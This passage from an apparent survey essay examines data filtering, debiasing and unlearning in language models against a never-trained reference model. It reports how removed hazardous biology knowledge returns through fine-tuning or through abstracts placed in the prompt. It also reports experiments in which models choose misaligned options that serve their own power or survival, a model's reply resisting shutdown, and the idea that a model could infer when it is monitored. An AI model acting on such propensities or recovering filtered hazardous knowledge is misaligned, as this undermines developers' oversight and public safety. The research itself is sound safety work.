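Developers still have good reason to work on pretraining data. In a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, bias scores rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall scores changed little afterward, even when the developers trained the model to follow instructions. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to begin in pretraining.

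### Swapping the genders

Counterfactual data augmentation changes examples instead of deleting them. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a program randomly swaps "he" and "she" and the related pronouns throughout the training text. For example, "The nurse said she was tired" may become "The nurse said he was tired". This is meant to weaken the link between pronouns and occupations while keeping everything else the model learns from the text.

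Sellam and colleagues trained the language model BERT with 25 seeds on ordinary text. They then made debiased models in two ways, by training each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on swapped text, and by training 25 new models on swapped text from the start for two million steps. To measure bias, they added a small classifier that predicts whom a pronoun refers to and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and the actual share of women in it.

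| Training | Average bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.42 | 62.6% |
| Ordinary text, then 50,000 steps of swapped text | 0.26 | 62.3% |
| Swapped text from the start | 0.19 | 62.2% |

Retraining noise explains much of any single model's score, though not the average of 0.42. The 25 ordinary models scored from about 0.1 to 0.7. If the scores are normally distributed, that range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.15, almost as large as the 0.16 reduction from the extra training. The models with extra training scored from 0.0 to 0.4. Someone who compared one ordinary model with one debiased model from a different seed would therefore find more bias in the debiased model nearly one time in five. Some of the variation came from training the small classifier, but Sellam and colleagues found that the pretraining seed contributed a large share.

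The reduction was clearly detectable (p = 0.001) because each model with extra training could be compared with the same model before that training. The difference between the two debiased versions was less certain, with a p-value of 0.13 after allowing for variation in both seeds and occupations. Allowing for variation in seeds alone would have given a p-value of 0.005 and a much more confident conclusion.

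The models trained on swapped text from the start are the reference A(D′), and the extra training is an attempt to approximate it with less computation. It took 2.5% as many steps and achieved about 70% of the reduction. The reference is imperfect because the training procedure changed along with the data. Those models had to predict 20 hidden words per passage instead of 80.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, applied a similar change to OLMo 2. They took checkpoints from early in pretraining and found sentences in which the model identified the right person only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In the batch of training documents leading up to each checkpoint, they changed the stereotypical pronouns wherever a profession from those sentences appeared. They then went back to the previous checkpoint and repeated that part of the training, which took 500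 steps for the one-billion-parameter model and 150 for the seven-billion-parameter one.

Bias fell in both models, and more in the smaller one. Nadkarni and colleagues had selected sentences on which the model was biased, so bias would probably fall somewhat on any rerun. To account for this, they also repeated the training on the original documents. Even runs with identical data and starting weights gave different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors. Their reference is also narrower than a model trained on swapped text throughout, because all training before the altered batch stayed the same.

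### Erasing the concept from inside the model

Retraining would be unnecessary if a developer could remove gender directly from a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each input. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property in this way and measure how the model's predictions change. A standard technique trains a simple classifier to detect the property, finds the direction w (of length 1) that the classifier relies on, and subtracts that component from each representation h:

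h′ = h − (w · h) w.

It repeats this until no such classifier beats guessing. If w is (1, 0), for example, the representation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a classifier can detect a property in BERT's representations doesn't show how much BERT relies on it. Finding gender in a representation is therefore not evidence that gender influences the output. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) instead train the model further with an added penalty, so that its representations stop carrying the chosen concept. They use the resulting model to estimate the concept's effect on a model's predictions, and suggest that it could also help reduce bias.

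Neither method necessarily produces a model that never learned the concept. The subtraction removes only what a linear classifier can find. Suppose a network stores two numbers, and the person is a woman exactly when both have the same sign. No straight line separates the women from the men, but a later layer can recover the gender by multiplying the two numbers. The later layers were also trained on representations that included gender, and a network without that information would have learned different weights. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even though its outputs matched those of a reference trained only on English, which is another reason to doubt that these methods are equivalent to never learning the concept.

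Erasure and swapping also correspond to different reference models. A model trained on swapped text still learns that "she" refers to a woman, and lacks only the link between gender and occupations. Complete erasure would remove both, so the result would resemble a model trained on text with no gendered words. This isn't a problem for Elazar and colleagues, who use erasure to explain a model, not to imitate another one. A developer who wants to use erasure instead of retraining would have to compare the result with models trained on the altered data, over several random seeds.

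### Whether such a model exists

All of this assumes that some version of the data lacks the bias, which Yahia and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Their 25 data recipes produced broadly similar patterns of bias, and models' preference for the stereotyped wording tended to be strongest where its words occurred together most often in the training text. They suggest that a model learns stereotypes from the same word patterns it learns language from. If so, removing all the relevant text would leave too little to train a fluent model.

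Defenders can reply that a specification needs only a particular change to the data, not an unbiased dataset. Brunet and colleagues reduced one measured association with no apparent loss on a word-analogy test, and Jain and colleagues improved accuracy for one group without claiming to have removed all bias. This reply is reasonable as long as nobody describes the resulting model as "without bias".

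Bias is harder to remove when other features correlate with gender. Suppose the insurance company deletes the gender field and trains on occupation. Half the claimants are nurses, 90% of them women, and half are mechanics, 10% of them women. With the original averages of $6,000 for women and $8,000 for men, the model predicts $6,200 for nurses and $7,800 for mechanics. Women then get $6,360 on average and men $7,640, so 64% of the gap remains. Adding gender-swapped copies doesn't help, because the copies keep their occupations and the averages for nurses and mechanics stay the same. Deleting the $4,000 claims closes the gap, but only if the company can identify them.

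Text contains many more such connections. Brunet and colleagues found that some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones. After BERT trained entirely on text with swapped pronouns, its average bias score was still 0.19, perhaps because names and other gendered words still carried the association. Nadkarni and colleagues accept that the documents they changed don't fully explain the bias, but argue that an experiment can show that certain text contributes to a bias without showing that it is the only cause.

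Choosing which data to alter also requires a value judgment. Brunet and colleagues tested a second association, in which musical instruments are closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones. In the *New York Times* embeddings it measured 1.32, stronger than the link between gender and science. They regarded it as benign, and few people would want to remove it, but the formula does not distinguish it from the gender association.

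The swapping rule involves similar choices. Random swapping makes the pronouns near "nurse" about evenly male and female, while Nadkarni and colleagues' rule reverses the stereotype in the documents it changes. A developer could also try to match the actual proportions of men and women in each occupation. Any rule applied to all text will create some false statements. Several articles in Brunet and colleagues' list are about estrogen and women's health, and swapping their pronouns would apply the findings to men.

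Supporters of altered data can answer that ordinary web text reflects choices too, and that people can at least inspect and dispute the choices in a written swapping rule. Kusner and colleagues similarly start from the fact that past decisions in areas such as lending and policing were often unfair, so a model that reproduces them isn't neutral. The medical errors are easier to avoid, since a developer could limit the swaps to sentences about occupations. But that requires another rule to identify those sentences, and a sentence about a midwife's own pregnancy would be hard to classify.

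## When the reference model is not the behavior wanted

A model can match its reference exactly and still behave badly, because the reference is whatever model the remaining data produce. Several groups have trained reference models from scratch, so there is direct evidence of how they behave.

### Reciting text that was removed

A publisher who asks a developer to remove a book probably expects the model to stop reciting it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining without a text stops a model from reciting it. They trained models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for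 about 152,000 of these 50-token passages. They deleted every exact copy of those passages and retrained from scratch.

The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages, and the share was similar at every model size. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. Many were templates, such as genealogy pages that repeat the same sentences with a different surname. A much stricter filter, which deleted any text sharing five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, lowered the share to about 1% but also removed about 31% of the training data. The passages that models still completed were mostly patterns that a model can continue without memorizing them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

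Much of the 40% therefore comes from defining the forget set too narrowly. The publisher's request in the textbook example covers excerpts and altered copies, so a reference model for that request would recite less. But it might still recite standard definitions that other books print in nearly the same words. Similarly, if the insurance company always pays $400 for a cracked windshield, a model never trained on the claimant's file can still state the correct settlement, which could disappoint the claimant.

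A dishonest developer could also exploit a narrow definition. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 scrambled copies of each, in one version replacing half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on those copies, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the original word for word. A developer could delete a book, keep scrambled copies, and claim that no long passage from it remained in the data. Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text, even when the result matches a model retrained without the deleted data.

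### Knowledge that comes back

A model released without hazardous knowledge can still acquire it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

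The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On questions about the removed biology, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens on that subject, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a network to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. It quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the removed biology.

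This resistance is large compared with earlier safeguards but small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's training data, and the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They argue that good data would be harder to obtain, since the datasets and questions for WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark they used, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

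An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts. The added danger may be limited, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this, by training a model without the hazardous material and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

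Later experiments removed knowledge more thoroughly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical tokens and kept the surrounding text. To predict medical text as well as their filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they deleted whole documents instead, it needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

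Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning would restore the lost medical ability. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, with a different subject and different safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained without certain documents will be much harder to retrain than one that has unlearned them.

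Developers of biological models already rely on data filtering. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some abilities that could be misused. But the developers have no model trained with that data from the start to compare it with, so nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

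A developer can make a model that resists relearning more than a never-trained model does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though the tradeoff improved with model size. Such a model would fail a strict test of retrain equivalence because it learns medicine more slowly than a never-trained model, but it is better than the reference for a developer who wants dangerous knowledge to be hard to recover.

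### Models that are worse without the data

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing toxic text from the training data can make a model more toxic once developers train or steer it further. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. Posts from 4chan made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the researchers trained on each mixture with two random seeds.

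The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering shifts the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Preference training teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
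| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can reduce it without disturbing as much else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text.

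Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity score but also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering of the 4chan model, however, gave less toxicity than strong steering of the clean one, with less damage to its predictions. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and helped less above that. The evidence that toxic data also protects against adversarial prompts is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, but with only 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance.

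Whether removing toxic text from the training data makes the reference model less toxic depends on which stages the training procedure A includes. If A is pretraining alone, the model trained without toxic text is less toxic than the one trained with it. If A also includes steering, the model trained without toxic text is more toxic, and matching it would make the deployed model worse.

Filtering out medical data had a different effect on later training. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

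Rathi and Radford think medicine differs from toxicity because a filtered model can recognize medical words as unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so a model has to learn which uses of them are toxic. Their explanation also predicts that filtered models will be worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both are unfamiliar, and they confirmed this. A developer who removed both subjects would find it hard to train the model to treat them differently.

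O'Brien and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can prevent a model from learning it. They suggest that a propensity, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) agrees but adds that filtering has not worked durably for some niche scientific topics. It relies partly on O'Brien and colleagues' own results, so it adds little independent support.

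### Training without text about AI

Some researchers worry that stories and papers about dangerous AI lead language models to behave as those texts describe. A developer with this worry might specify the behavior of a model never trained on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Alignment Pretraining*. They used a keyword filter to remove about 9% of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI, and replaced them by repeating text from the rest. They trained other models on unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly or well.

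Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and answered questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, such as designing its successor. Each question had two choices, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' intentions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The last column gives results after every model had the same further training, with a prompt describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

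| Pretraining data | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI text added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI text added only near the end | 67% | 42% |
| Aligned AI text added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Removing text about AI helped, but further training shrank the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the prompt. After that training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option less often than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may correct a behavior more easily if the model was exposed to it early, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But adding the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining left a model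 worse than the unfiltered one, so adding bad examples does not reliably help.

Adding descriptions of the behavior the researchers wanted was the most effective change. Even on questions drawn from textbooks, for which they had written no matching documents, it lowered the rate before further training from 40% to 6%. Adding fictional stories about kind and reliable AI companions worked much less well, perhaps because the stories contained little about high-stakes decisions. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points in the models trained on aligned AI text.

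Results from a personality test suggest why removing text about AI had less effect. Before further training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, and its scores were closer to those random answers would produce. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave. The filter had removed good examples along with bad ones, and nothing replaced them.

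These results come from one training run per mixture, and the error bars cover only changes in prompt wording. Retraining noise probably doesn't explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it might explain the difference between 34% and 28%. The questions are also much simpler than real decisions, and a model that picks the right option on a two-choice test might not make the same choice during a long task. Adding aligned text did not prevent one known failure, in which narrow training on unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more generally.

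### What the remaining data contribute

If the reference is a model never trained on certain data, the developer doesn't have to write down the right answers, but the model's responses still depend on the remaining data. Tice and colleagues trained a model on filtered data that contained very little text about AI, and before further training it still chose the misaligned option nearly a third of the time.

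Some of the relevant text may be hard to recognize. A filter for discussions of AI would miss many stories about a struggle to survive, and Grosse and colleagues linked that kind of text to a model's reply about not wanting to be shut down. *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from filtered data.

Choosing what to remove also involves values. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that governments or companies could use the methods behind safety filters to remove viewpoints and historical events from training data. Keyword filters can remove particular facts, while filters based on language models can remove more abstract ideas. Someone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A refusal shows users that a rule exists,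 but a model that never learned about an event may give no sign that anything is missing.

Supporters of the reference approach can reply that direct rules contain value judgments too, and that people can challenge a published filtering rule, like a rule for swapping pronouns. This reply is good when the aim is to remove a particular influence, but weaker when the aim is good behavior, because publishing what someone removed doesn't explain why the remaining text should produce good behavior.

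Direct targets state the desired result, such as refusing certain requests or scoring below a limit on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer can check them without training a reference model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a direct target that keeps hazardous knowledge available for approved uses. The method trains a model to answer hazardous questions only if the reply begins with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The provider's software inserts the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt still gets a refusal. But the knowledge remains in the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights could insert the marker and retrieve it. The method is therefore better suited to a company that keeps its model's weights private than to one that releases them.

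### Choosing a target for each goal

For privacy, a reference model never trained on the data is usually the better target. The claimant objects to the effect of one file, and matching the reference removes that effect without restricting what the model says about other claims. If the reference can still infer the settlement from other sources, the company may also need a direct rule against disclosing it. That rule should cover similar claims too, or the refusal will single out the claimant.

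A publisher might object that a developer trained on a book without permission, or that the model copies the book's text, and these two copyright complaints call for different targets. For the first, the publisher can reasonably ask for a model without anything gained from the book, including derived abilities. The second requires a limit on how much of the book's text the model may output. Liu and colleagues' retrained models would meet the first request, though only for the exact passages the researchers deleted, and they would often exceed the output limit.

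With hazardous knowledge, the developer cares about what a person could do with the model's help. A direct limit on that ability is a better target than retrain equivalence, and the limit should cover attackers who fine-tune the model or supply documents. Filtering the data is still one of the best ways to meet such a limit, especially for a model with public weights, and a filtered model is a useful comparison for testing unlearning methods. But developers have no reason to weaken a safeguard like Glarou and Jaggi's because it makes the model harder to retrain than one that never had the data. Even oracle matching, which copies the reference's outputs, would be the wrong goal if the reference could easily learn the missing material.

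A never-trained reference is least suitable for specifying a model's character. A developer who wants an honest model has to say what honesty requires when, for example, a user asks for a comforting lie, and removing examples of dishonesty doesn't answer that. Tice and colleagues' results favor describing the wanted behavior in the training data, and filtering added little once those descriptions were there. They would still consider removing some texts, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Removing them would limit what the model knows, but the developer would still have to describe how it should behave when it believes that nobody is watching.
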